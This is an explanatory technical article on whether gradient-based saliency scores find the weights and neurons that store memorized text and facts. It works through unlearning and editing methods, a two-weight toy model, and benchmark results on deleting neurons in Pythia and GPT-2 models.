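# Do gradient-selected weights hold the knowledge that unlearning and editing try to remove?

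## What it means to locate knowledge in a model's weights

Knowledge localization is the attempt to find which parts of a neural network account for a passage it can reproduce or a skill it has. Unlearning and model editing both depend on it. Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain material, and model editing is meant to replace one stored fact with another. Many methods of both kinds change only a small share of the model's weights. They often choose these weights using gradient-based scores, on the assumption that high-scoring weights hold the unwanted knowledge.

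In an early case of the problem, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, queried GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion weights. Without access to those weights, they got back one person's full name, email address, phone number, fax number and physical address, all accurate. Newer models also leak personal data. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures, and more than half of the queries about home addresses returned a consistent address. These addresses were not necessarily right, since a model can repeat the same wrong one.

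Suppose the person in such a case asks the company to make the model stop. An engineer could filter the output, but the address would stay in the model for anyone who got around the filter. Retraining without the offending web page would mean paying for the whole training run again. The engineer would like to find the weights responsible for that one address and change only those. The model should still recognize the person's name, the street and the format of a postal address, and lose only the link between them.

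### Weights, neurons and gradients

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, which for a text of n tokens is

L(θ) = −log f(x₁) − log f(x₂ | x₁) − … − log f(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

θ stands for all the weights, and each f is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. If the model gives each token of a 20-token address a probability of one half, the loss on the address is about 13.9 (with natural logarithms). If each probability rises to 0.99, the loss drops to 0.2, and a model that always picks the most likely token will output the address whenever it is given the right preceding text.

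The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. A gradient of 0.3 means that adding 0.001 to the weight adds about 0.0003 to the loss. Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent, the crudest form of unlearning, moves each weight in the direction that raises the loss on the unwanted text. Gradients can also be used to choose weights. A gradient saliency score ranks weights or neurons by a gradient, usually that of the loss on the unwanted material. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) bases an unlearning method for image models on this idea.

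In language models the search mostly goes on inside the feed-forward layers. A transformer, the standard architecture, stacks two sorts of layer: attention layers carry information from one token position to another, and feed-forward layers work on each position separately. A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a nonlinear function, which yields a long list of activations h₁, h₂, …, hₘ. It then adds up:

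output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₘvₘ

Each h is the activation of one neuron, a single number that varies with the text, and each v is that neuron's value vector, a fixed list of weights. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives four neurons per input dimension as the typical ratio, so a layer with a 4,096-dimensional input would have about 16,000 neurons.

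Given this sum, the layer can be read as a memory. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectured that a neuron's incoming weights, called its key, respond to some pattern in the text, and that its value vector represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. The neuron's activation sets how much of the value vector is added to the output. If the conjecture is right, the address might be stored in a few value vectors whose neurons become active after the person's name. Setting a neuron's activation to zero, called zero-out ablation, removes its value vector from the sum.

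However, the formula holds whether or not any single vector contains something a person could name. The feed-forward layers also need not hold all of a model's knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) list as a limitation that they adopted the assumption from earlier work that knowledge sits mainly in these layers, and left out attention layers.

### Unlearning, editing and the retrained model

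Fan and colleagues set out the unlearning problem in its usual form. A model has been trained on a dataset, and its owner marks part of that dataset, the forget set, for removal. The rest is the retain set, on which the model should behave as before. The goal is an updated model that performs like the gold standard, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. The retrained model also shows how many questions about the forget set a model can answer correctly without training on it, by guessing or by inference from other material.

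Producing that reference for a large language model is too expensive, so experimenters work with knowledge that the model acquires late in training. Lee and colleagues fine-tune an existing model (train it further) on the retain set only and use the result as their standard.

The standard concerns the influence of particular examples, whereas the person who complained cares about content. If the address also appears on a page outside the forget set, a retrained model may recite it, and an unlearning method that left the address in place would still meet the standard. The standard also compares behavior rather than weights. Training runs from different random starting points end with different weights, so an unlearned model can produce all the same outputs as the retrained one without having the same weights. A suitable change in any of several places in the network may be enough.

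To edit a fact, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, write it as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris", "is located in" and "France". The edit should make the model complete "Paris is located in" with a different object. They also measure whether the change carries over to paraphrases ("is situated in") and whether neighboring subjects such as Marseille keep their true answers. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes the common method, locate-then-edit, which identifies an internal computation associated with the fact, determines the output that computation should give for the new answer, and updates the weights to produce that output.

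An edit can also remove information. Ha and colleagues remove people's addresses by training the model to connect each person with an invented address. The retraining standard doesn't suit this method well, because a model that had never seen the real address would be unlikely to give that particular false one.

### Sequences, facts and capabilities

Saying that a model contains an address can mean that the model can reproduce it as text. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, split a text into a prefix and a suffix. They count the text as memorized if the model, given the prefix and always choosing the most likely next token, reproduces the suffix almost word for word. Studies differ on how closely the output must match the original. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, require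 the model to reproduce the whole email address, phone number or IP address exactly, while *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes near-verbatim criteria that accept any output within a fixed distance of the original.

A fact is a relation that stays the same when the wording changes. A model has learned the address as a fact if it can answer "Where does she live?" and also address an envelope to her, though neither request resembles the web page. A model may recite a contact page when given its first line but fail to answer the question. It may also answer the question after seeing the address in many phrasings, without reproducing any of them. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Sander and colleagues for the point that the degree of verbatim memorization does not necessarily predict whether a question will elicit the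 information.

A hazardous capability is broader than a memorized passage or a single fact. To guide someone through making a pathogen, a model needs many facts and the skill to combine them and troubleshoot, and much of that is ordinary biology. Researchers can't elicit the capability with one prefix or edit it by rewriting the object of one fact, and a forget set can only sample it.

Success with one of these is therefore weak evidence about the others. In recitation, every token depends on the ones before it, so disrupting an early token can prevent the model from producing the rest of the string without removing the underlying fact. To remove a fact, a method has to work on phrasings that the engineer never tried. Removing a capability has the further problem that the model may infer some of the removed material from what it keeps.

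The research also concentrates on factual knowledge. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) observes that most editing work deals with declarative facts because they are the most tractable case, which leaves open whether the patterns found there hold for other kinds of learning. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most unlearning work also targets specific factual information and that capabilities have been studied less. Hase and colleagues similarly caution that their own experiments use short English prompts about a limited set of relations.

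### Three things "localized" can mean

Hase and colleagues define localization as identifying the components of a model responsible for a certain behavior, but "responsible" can mean different things. Researchers who say they have localized a person's address in certain weights may mean that the model needs those weights to produce the address, that training stored it there, or that updating those weights removes it best. The size of the component also varies. SalUn works with individual weights, Chang and colleagues look for neurons, and Hase and colleagues compare layers. Localizing the address to a layer still leaves thousands of neurons to choose among.

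Deletion tests whether the model needs the weights. Chang and colleagues switch off the neurons that a localization method has picked and measure how far the output drifts from the memorized text. They also check whether other memorized texts survive. Without that check the test would prove little, because a model can need weights that don't hold the particular text. For example, it can produce nothing without its token embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers, but nobody would say that the table holds this address. Similarly, deleting a neuron that becomes active wherever a text calls for a house number would remove this address along with everyone else's. The test can also miss weights that do hold the address, since a model with two copies may still produce it after losing one.

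Causal tracing, which much of the editing literature uses, is related to deletion. The experimenter corrupts the subject's name in the prompt, restores one internal activation from a run on the original prompt, and measures how much of the right answer's probability comes back. A large recovery shows that information about the answer passes through that point, but the information may have come from weights elsewhere in the model.

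Whether training wrote the knowledge into particular weights is therefore a separate question. One way to study it is to plant knowledge in known weights. Chang and colleagues choose value vectors at random, freeze everything else, and train only the chosen vectors on a sentence about something that became known after the model's training data ended. They then know where the knowledge is and can check whether a localization method finds it. This setup is artificial because ordinary training adjusts all the weights at once. Lee and colleagues, who also planted knowledge, acknowledge that it is unclear whether their findings extend to models that learned in the ordinary way.

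A transplant avoids confining the knowledge in advance. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, take a model before and after it has learned a fact and copy selected weights from the later version into the earlier one. In its basic form the grafted model is

θ_grafted = θ_before + γ × (θ_after − θ_before)

where γ is 1 for the weights to copy and 0 for the others. If the earlier model now produces the fact, the copied weights were sufficient. Copying everything except those weights shows whether they were necessary. Nief and colleagues also let γ change from one token position to the next, so that they can see at which point in a sentence the new weights matter. The method needs both versions of the model, which suits knowledge from fine-tuning better than something a model picked up during its original training.

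Testing the claim that updating the chosen weights removes the address best requires a comparison with other weights. In a random-mask control, the experimenter runs the same unlearning procedure on the chosen weights and on an equally large set drawn at random. Without such a control, removing the address without damaging other knowledge shows only that the chosen weights were a good enough place to intervene. Hase and colleagues make the same objection to much of the earlier research. They argue that a successful edit at the suggested location does not show that the location was necessary or the best available.

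The comparison also has to be fair, because a model that forgets more usually also loses more of what it should keep. Lee and colleagues compare forgetting at the point where general performance has fallen to 95 percent of its starting value, and along the whole course of unlearning. For editing, the counterpart is a sweep over possible edit sites. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measures editing success directly across token positions and groups of layers, rather than relying on causal tracing alone to choose the site.

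Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that a change in one layer could therefore override what another contributes, so the best place to intervene might not be where the knowledge is stored.

In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) treat these questions separately in a study of models that connect faces with personal facts. They use causal tracing to find where the model uses a person's identity and transplants to find where it stores that identity. To choose where to edit, they look for the location with the least overlap between squared gradients from questions about the person and squared gradients from questions about what the image shows. Low overlap predicts little interference, but confirming that prediction requires actual updates at competing locations.

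### Why engineers want localization

The main attraction of localized unlearning is that the model loses less of the knowledge and ability it was supposed to keep. Lee and colleagues say localized unlearning arose from the complaint that unrestrained updates erode general knowledge. Ko and colleagues add that a good retain set is hardest to obtain after deployment, and that rebuilding one from personal data recreates the privacy risk that unlearning was meant to end. Without a retain set, an engineer depends more on changing the right weights.

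Updating fewer weights should also take less computation, but updating a random tenth of them would save just as much as updating a carefully chosen tenth, and choosing the weights takes extra computation. Ha and colleagues object that tracing the internal circuits of a production model takes a lot of computation and would need repeating after every update. Gradient scores seem appealing by comparison because they use quantities that training already computes.

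Locating knowledge might also help make its removal last. According to Ha and colleagues, existing unlearning methods tend to suppress the surface traces of unwanted data but leave its influence in the parameters, where further training or a change in numerical precision can bring it back. If the address is still stored in certain value vectors and the update has only stopped the model from accessing them, a little more training may restore that access. Changing the vectors themselves should leave less to recover, if training did store the address there. A relearning test can check this by training the unlearned model a little further, on related text or a small part of the forget set, to see whether the address returns.

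## How gradient scores choose weights, and when they disagree with deletion

An engineer who wants to change only the weights a model uses to recall one address has to rank billions of weights, and testing each one separately would take far too long. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce a gradient for every weight. Some methods score each weight by the size of its gradient alone, others multiply the gradient by the weight, and others compare it with the gradient on material the model should keep. Only some of these scores estimate the effect of deleting a weight.

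### Sensitivity to a small change

SalUn uses the simplest score. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the forget-set loss with respect to weight θᵢ. The saliency mask is

mᵢ = 1 if |gᵢ| ≥ γ, otherwise 0

and the unlearned model has the weights

θᵢ(new) = θᵢ + mᵢΔθᵢ

where Δθᵢ is the change that the unlearning procedure makes. Fan and colleagues compute the mask on the original model and find the median a good enough threshold γ, which leaves half of the weights free to change. The gradient comes from the ordinary training loss on the correct labels. The update usually comes from a different loss: they train the model to give the forget images random wrong labels, while continuing to train it on the retain set. The mask therefore picks the weights that most affect the right answer, and the procedure uses them to teach wrong ones.

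A hard threshold treats a weight just above the median like one far above it. *WSS-CL* (Tran and Le, 2025), an unlearning method for image classifiers, instead multiplies each weight's update by |2(σ(gᵢ) − 0.5)|, where gᵢ is the weight's gradient and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For small gradients this factor is close to half the gradient's size, so a weight with a gradient of 0.002 gets about a thousandth of its normal update. Fan and colleagues also tried a soft threshold, but it did no better than the hard one.

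Both versions of the score measure sensitivity to a small change in the weight θᵢ. They leave out the weight's size, so they don't estimate how much it currently contributes.

### The effect of removing a weight

Deleting a weight changes it by −θᵢ, which need not be small. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point, gives the resulting change in the loss:

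L(θ with θᵢ = 0) − L(θ) = −θᵢgᵢ + ½θᵢ²Hᵢᵢ + higher terms

Hᵢᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to θᵢ, or how fast the gradient changes as the weight changes. The first-order approximation keeps only −θᵢgᵢ, whose absolute value is the weight-times-gradient score.

Multiplying each weight by its gradient can reverse the ranking given by the gradient alone. Suppose one weight is 0.001 with a gradient of 5, and another is 2 with a gradient of 0.1. By gradient alone, the first weight scores 50 times higher. After multiplying, the first scores 0.005 and the second 0.2, so the second scores 40 times higher. The first weight scores low because it is already close to zero, so deleting it hardly changes the model.

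Weight times gradient comes from pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a network smaller. *WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a method for unlearning in language models, identifies one part of its score with the pruning score SNIP and derives it by multiplying a weight by 1 + μ. Setting μ to −1 deletes the weight, but the paper notes that its Taylor expansion is valid only for small μ. The score therefore estimates the effect of deleting a weight with a formula that is reliable only for much smaller changes.

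### A model with two weights

A small example shows how far off the formula can be. Let the probability of the correct token be

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂)

with weights w = (4, 0.5) and inputs a = (1, 8). Each weight contributes 4 to the sum, which is 8. The model gives the token a probability of 0.99966, and the loss, −log p, is 0.000335. The gradient with respect to each weight is −(1 − p)aᵢ, which is −0.000335 for w₁ and −0.00268 for w₂.

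| Quantity | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.000335 | 0.00268 |
| First-order estimate of deletion, −wᵢgᵢ | 0.00134 | 0.00134 |
| Estimate with the curvature term added | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| Actual rise in loss when that weight alone is zero | 0.0178 | 0.0178 |

The gradient for w₂ is eight times as large as for w₁, yet deleting either weight has the same effect. The difference comes only from the inputs. Doubling a₂ and halving w₂ would leave the model's output unchanged but double the gradient for w₂. Scoring the inputs instead, as one would score neurons, reverses the order, because the gradient with respect to aᵢ is −(1 − p)wᵢ, which is eight times larger in magnitude for a₁. Multiplying each weight by its gradient avoids this problem because the rescaling cancels.

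Weight times gradient ranks the weights correctly here but underestimates the rise in loss by a factor of about 13. When the model is this confident, its loss is close to e⁻ᶻ, where z is the sum w₁a₁ + w₂a₂. Reducing z by 4 multiplies the loss by about 54. The first-order estimate assumes the initial slope stays constant, so it predicts a loss only five times as large. Adding the curvature term still gives less than a quarter of the true rise.

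### Small gradients on well-memorized text

The factor (1 − p) also appears in full-sized language models. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of the correct next token is −(1 − p), and the gradients for all weights pass through the token scores. If training raises the probability of an address token from 0.5 to 0.99, this derivative shrinks fiftyfold. The gradient is therefore smallest on the text the model has memorized best. Saturation here means that the model is so certain that a small change to any weight barely moves the loss, however much the weight contributes.

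Saturation can change the ranking of the weights because it shrinks gradients more on passages the model has memorized better. A forget set usually contains passages memorized to different degrees. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a derivative about 1,500 times as large as one with a probability of 0.99966. When a method averages gradients over the forget set, half-learned passages can determine most of the mask, even if the memorized ones are the reason for the deletion request. Gradients from different passages can also cancel. A weight with gradients of 0.3 on one passage and −0.3 on another has an average gradient of zero, though both passages are sensitive to it.

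In *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026) present small gradients as an obstacle to unlearning, though as a motivation for their method rather than a measured result. The method, GRIN, adds random noise to the selected weights before unlearning starts, to give the updates larger gradients. The noise may help the update, but GRIN computes its scores before adding it, so it can't correct a ranking that saturation has distorted.

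### Why single-weight effects do not add up

Deleting both weights in the example reduces the sum to zero and the probability to 0.5. The loss rises by about 0.693, which is about 19 times the sum of the increases from deleting each weight alone. Deleting only one leaves the probability at 0.982, so the model would still output the token. An experimenter who deleted one weight at a time would conclude that neither mattered much.

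The Taylor expansion for two weights includes an interaction term, w₁w₂H₁₂, where H₁₂ is the rate at which the gradient for w₁ changes as w₂ moves. Scores for single weights leave this term out. In the example, it adds 0.0054, bringing the second-order estimate for deleting both weights to 0.0134. This is still about 50 times too small, so including pairwise interactions would not be enough when the change is this large and the loss this curved.

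Interactions can also make the effects of single deletions add up to more than the effect of deleting the weights together. Suppose two weights act in series, so that the product w₁w₂, again equal to 8, replaces the sum in the formula for p. Deleting either weight brings the product to zero and raises the loss by 0.693. Deleting both raises it by the same amount, so adding the single effects gives twice the true total. Several weights may therefore each have a high score because they form one chain, rather than because each contains a separate share of the knowledge.

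Redundancy affects deletion tests as much as it affects gradients. Chang and colleagues zeroed every neuron, one at a time, and scored each by how much the loss on the memorized text rose. They inferred from their results that single-neuron effects do not reliably predict the effect of removing many neurons at once. Scoring one passage this way in Pythia-6.9B, a research model with 6.9 billion weights, took about eight and a half hours on one graphics processor. Testing every pair would be impractical, because a layer with 16,000 neurons has about 128 million pairs.

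### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients try to deal with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points between zero and the actual value. For a layer with activations h = (h₁, …, hₘ), Chang and colleagues calculate

IGᵢ = hᵢ × ∫₀¹ [∂P(αh)/∂hᵢ] dα

Here P(αh) is the probability of the correct next token when every activation in the layer is multiplied by α. As α rises from 0 to 1, the activations grow from zero to their normal values, and the integral adds up the gradients, including the large ones that occur before the probability gets close to 1. The integral is approximated with 20 steps, and the result is averaged over the tokens of the memorized suffix. This took about 43 minutes for the same kind of passage in Pythia-6.9B, and using up to 300 steps brought no improvement.

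Because all the activations move together, the scores in a layer add up to P(h) − P(0), the total change in probability when the whole layer goes from zero to its normal state. If we apply the same calculation to the loss in the two-weight example, growing both weights together from zero, each weight scores 0.346, half of the 0.693 that deleting both would add. The scores now add up to the right total, and they are large enough to show that the pair matters. But 0.346 is still 19 times the effect of deleting either weight alone, because integrated gradients give each weight a share of the joint effect, whether or not another weight could replace it.

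The path also covers only one layer at a time. If the two contributions in the example came from neurons in different layers, each layer's path would leave the other contribution at full strength. Each neuron's score would then be only about 0.018, the drop in probability from 0.99966 to 0.982, and the redundancy would again hide both contributions. Neurons in different layers can back each other up in this way because all the layers add to the same running total.

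*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) scales one neuron at a time, leaves the others at their normal activations, and adds up gradients of the loss rather than of the probability. With enough steps, the sum equals the difference in loss between the neuron's normal activation and zero. Deleting the neuron once would give the same number with less computation. As written, the formula also has the wrong sign for finding neurons that encode the forget set, which is how SIMU describes the neurons it selects. A neuron that helps produce the answer lowers the loss as its activation rises, so its score is negative, but SIMU selects neurons whose scores exceed a set fraction of the highest score in their layer.

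### Comparing what to forget with what to keep

None of the scores so far separates weights specific to this address from weights that help with any address. Several methods therefore use a second gradient, computed on the retain set or on all the training data.

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, score weights by the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. As *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) writes it out, this is an average of squared gradients:

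Fᵢ(D) = average over the examples in D of (gradient of that example's loss with respect to θᵢ)²

Squaring before averaging prevents gradients of opposite sign from canceling. Foster and colleagues select a weight if Fᵢ(forget) > αFᵢ(train), where the training set includes the forget set, and then shrink it:

θᵢ(new) = βθᵢ, with β = min(λFᵢ(train)/Fᵢ(forget), 1)

The settings α and λ control how specialized a weight must be and how strongly the method shrinks it. With λ = 1, a weight whose score on the forget set is 50 times its score on the training set keeps only 2 percent of its value. Foster and colleagues first consider zeroing every weight with a nonzero score on the forget set, but reject this cruder rule because it would ruin performance on everything else. They can calculate the training scores once and then discard the training data, which is useful to a company that doesn't want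 to store personal records just so it can unlearn them later. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) adapts the method to unlabeled data by replacing the Fisher score with the gradient of the size of the model's output.

The argument for the Fisher score is closely related to deletion. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient is zero, so the first-order term for the training set vanishes and ½θᵢ²Hᵢᵢ is the leading term. Foster and colleagues treat the Fisher score as a substitute for Hᵢᵢ that takes little compute. When they compare the forget and training scores for the same weight, the factor ½θᵢ² cancels, so the comparison estimates how much more deleting the weight would raise the loss on the forget set than on the training set.

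However, that substitution holds when the labels come from the model's own predictions. Squared gradients on the true labels can be far smaller than the curvature where the model is confident. In the two-weight example, the second derivative, p(1 − p)aᵢ², is about 3,000 times the squared gradient, (1 − p)²aᵢ². If the model has memorized the address but is unsure about most other text, the comparison will understate how much the address depends on a weight. This bias should matter less when the model fits the address and the other text about equally well. Foster and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers rather than language models.

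WAGLE adds the retain set to weight times gradient. Jia and colleagues consider what happens to the forget loss if one weight changes slightly and the model then readjusts to keep the retain loss at its minimum. Calculating that readjustment exactly would require the full matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss. They replace it with a single number γ for every weight and no interactions between weights, which leads to

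Sᵢ = θᵢgᵢ − rᵢgᵢ/γ

where rᵢ is the gradient of the retain loss. WAGLE ranks weights by the size of Sᵢ and updates only the highest.

γ changes which weights this score selects. To remove hazardous knowledge and facts about fictional authors, Jia and colleagues set γ to one millionth. The retain part rᵢgᵢ/γ is then larger in magnitude than θᵢgᵢ wherever the retain gradient is more than a millionth of the weight. Since the ranking ignores signs, the method will tend to choose weights with large gradients on both the forget and retain sets. To reduce toxic output, they set γ to one million, which nearly eliminates the retain part and leaves weight times gradient.

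GRIN favors the opposite kind of weight, one to which the forget set is sensitive and the retain set is not:

scoreᵢ = |gᵢ| / (|rᵢ| + ε)

Anjarlekar and Pombra set ε to the 5th percentile of the retain gradients' sizes, which stops a retain gradient near zero from producing a very large score. Apart from ε, the ratio does not change when an input doubles and its weight halves, because both gradients double, but it also discards the gradients' absolute size. Ignoring ε, a weight with a forget gradient of 0.001 and a retain gradient of 0.00001 scores 100, while one with gradients of 0.1 and 0.01 scores 10. The same small step on the second weight would raise the forget loss 100 times as much. Anjarlekar and Pombra criticize WAGLE for treating weights independently and argue for considering their joint direction, yet GRIN's formula also scores each weight separately.

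Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, compare gradients for whole modules of the network in a method called MemFlex. They replace the correct answer with a random one, compute the gradient, repeat this five times and average. They do the same for material to keep. MemFlex updates a module only if two conditions hold:

- The forget and retain gradients point in sufficiently different directions, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them.
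- The average size of the forget gradient exceeds a threshold.

If the two gradients point the same way, a step that disrupts the unwanted answers will probably disrupt the wanted ones too. Random answers also reduce the saturation problem, because when the model is certain of the address, a wrong answer has a high loss and a large gradient. In the two-weight example, switching to the wrong outcome makes the gradients about 3,000 times as large. But the gradient then partly reflects whatever the model needs to produce the random answer, which is presumably why Tian and colleagues average over several random answers. Working with modules loses detail, since a cosine near zero can hide many individual weights in conflict.

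Researchers often describe high-scoring weights as where the knowledge is stored. Anjarlekar and Pombra refer to the parameters most responsible for memorizing the forget data, and *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for localization, describes methods of this kind as identifying where information might be stored. But the formulas use only the finished model and its current gradients, with no record of which weights changed when the model learned the address.

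### The case for using sensitivity anyway

One defense of gradient scores is that unlearning seldom deletes weights. It moves them in many small steps, and the gradient is the right score for a small step. In gradient ascent, a step changes each chosen weight by the step size η times its gradient gᵢ, which raises the forget loss by about η times the sum of gᵢ² over the chosen weights. For a fixed number of weights, choosing those with the largest gradients in magnitude maximizes that sum. Some optimizers move every weight by roughly the same amount. The rise then depends on the sum of |gᵢ|, and the same weights maximize it.

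The two-weight model supports this reply. Lowering w₁ by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.000003, and lowering w₂ by 0.01 raises it by about 0.000028. To bring the probability down to 0.5 by changing one weight, an engineer would have to move w₁ from 4 to −4 but w₂ only from 0.5 to −0.5. So w₂ is the easier weight to use, as its larger gradient indicates, even though deleting either weight has the same effect.

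Updating w₂ can also lower the probability further than deleting it can. Setting w₂ to zero leaves the probability at 0.982, while setting it to −0.5 cancels the contribution of w₁ without changing w₁. Chang and colleagues similarly warn that gradient-based editing may succeed without good localization, because an update can change weights in more ways than a deletion can. So w₂ can be the best weight to change even though w₁ contributes just as much to the answer, and a successful edit to w₂ would be poor evidence that the knowledge was in w₂ alone.

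This defense covers only methods that take small steps along the gradient they used for selection. Selective synaptic dampening can remove 98 percent of a weight at once, which is close to deletion. SalUn chooses weights using the correct labels but usually updates them using random ones, so the weights with the largest gradients at selection may not have the largest gradients during unlearning. SalUn's mask also stays fixed while the model changes. In the two-weight example, the factor (1 − p) grows about 1,500-fold as the probability falls from 0.99966 to 0.5. In a varied forget set, passages that barely affected the original mask could therefore dominate later updates.

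The forget gradient also does not measure collateral damage. The input to w₂ is large, and if it is equally large on other text, a step that removes the address could harm many other answers. The two-gradient methods are meant to predict this harm, but they too rely on estimates made before unlearning starts.

Even under ideal conditions, the advantage over a random mask depends on the mask's size. A random half of the weights contains, on average, half of the total squared gradient, so with equal step sizes SalUn's median threshold can at most double the first-step rise in forget loss compared with a random half. A mask covering 1 percent of the weights could give a hundredfold advantage over a random mask of the same size if nearly all of the squared gradient were concentrated there. Fan and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both report better results with their masks than with random ones,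 but a faster first step does not by itself explain a better final model, because a random set might reach the same forget loss with a few more steps.

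## Deleting the neurons that gradient scores choose

A gradient score predicts how much a neuron matters, and researchers can test the prediction by switching off the highest-scoring neurons. Chang and colleagues ran this test on five localization methods. They also planted sentences in known neurons and counted how many of those neurons each method found. They did not test plain gradient saliency, so integrated gradients is the method in their study closest to the scores that unlearning methods use.

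### Five ways to rank neurons

The simplest of the five, Activations, ranks neurons by how active they are while the model processes the text. It takes about 0.3 seconds per text in Pythia-6.9B. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as a layer's activations grow from zero. One-by-one zero-out deletes each neuron separately and records the rise in loss.

The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from pruning. Both learn a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron that multiplies its activation. The model's own weights stay frozen while training adjusts the mask to minimize

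loss on the memorized text + λ × penalty for neurons left on

The penalty pushes mask values toward 0, and the loss keeps on the neurons that the model needs to reproduce the text. Slimming starts every value at 1 and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. Hard Concrete makes the values random during training. For neuron i, with a trainable number aᵢ and a random number u between 0 and 1, it computes

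sᵢ = σ((log(u/(1 − u)) + log aᵢ)/β)

maskᵢ = min(1, max(0, 1.2sᵢ − 0.1))

The second line turns any sᵢ below 1/12 into exactly 0 and any above 11/12 into exactly 1, so training often runs with some neurons fully off. The penalty is the expected number of neurons left on. After training, neurons with a larger aᵢ rank higher.

Training a mask also uses gradients, but it measures them while other neurons are partly or fully off. If two neurons can replace each other, switching one off makes the other necessary, and the next gradient reflects that. However, the objective has no term for other texts, so a neuron that helps with every address is as likely to stay on as one that helps only with this address.

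### Finding a planted sentence

The injection benchmark, INJ, uses 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, Chang and colleagues train a random 1 percent or 0.1 percent of the value vectors in a fresh copy of the model until the average loss per token falls below 0.05. Each method then lists a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer, and its recall is

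recall = planted neurons on the list / all planted neurons

Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, so the 0.1 percent where training had put the sentence is about 524 neurons. With a list of the same size, integrated gradients found 29.3 percent of these neurons, Hard Concrete found 46.4 percent, and random choice found 0.1 percent. Integrated gradients did about 290 times better than chance, but roughly 370 of the 524 neurons on its list were wrong. An engineer who updated only the neurons on that list would miss most of the ones where training had put the sentence.

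Two features of the test make these figures look worse than they should. The planted neurons are spread unevenly across the layers, but the list takes the same number from each, so even a perfect method would recover only about 90 percent of them. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the vectors they trained may contribute nothing to the memorized sentence, and a method that correctly left those out would have lower recall.

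Integrated gradients also did not reliably beat Activations, which takes much less compute. In a variant where each method ranked neurons across the whole model, Activations recovered 21.2 percent in Pythia-6.9B and integrated gradients 19.7 percent. With lists five times as long, Activations recovered 50.2 percent and integrated gradients 28.9 percent. In GPT2-XL, the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2, integrated gradients recovered only 2.5 percent with the shorter list.

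Recall was generally lower in this variant because every method gave its highest scores to neurons in the bottom layers and picked almost none from the upper ones. The planted vectors were spread at random, so this skew came from the scores rather than from the location of the knowledge. A saliency mask with a single threshold for the whole model could have a similar skew.

### Deleting neurons from models that memorized text on their own

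The deletion benchmark, DEL, uses text that models memorized during their original training. Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL, setting aside five from each collection to tune the methods. For each passage, they switched off the top 0.1 or 0.5 percent of neurons in every layer except the lowest. They then measured the share of the passage's tokens that the model still predicted correctly when given the true preceding tokens. They repeated this measurement on the other memorized passages and measured perplexity on random text, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting that text.

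These are the results for Pythia-2.8B with 0.5 percent of neurons deleted:

| Method | Accuracy lost on the target (points) | Accuracy lost on other memorized passages (points) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 30.3 | 2.1 | 0.18 |
| One-by-one zero-out | 25.9 | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| Activations | 25.5 | 6.1 | 0.20 |
| Slimming | 45.1 | 7.0 | 0.49 |
| Hard Concrete | 53.2 | 10.5 | 0.56 |
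| Random | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

Deleting random neurons did almost nothing, so all five methods chose neurons that matter more than most. Integrated gradients looks the most selective. With it, the target lost about 14 points for every point lost elsewhere, compared with about 5 with Hard Concrete. But Hard Concrete also removed far more of the target, and as it deleted more neurons, its damage to other passages grew faster than its effect on the target.

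A fairer comparison holds the amount of forgetting roughly constant. Hard Concrete at 0.1 percent and integrated gradients at 0.5 percent come close to this on all three models:

| Model | Hard Concrete, 0.1%: target / others | Integrated gradients, 0.5%: target / others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 34.6 / 2.4 | 40.8 / 3.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 29.0 / 3.7 | 30.3 / 2.1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 29.2 / 3.8 | 32.3 / 4.9 |

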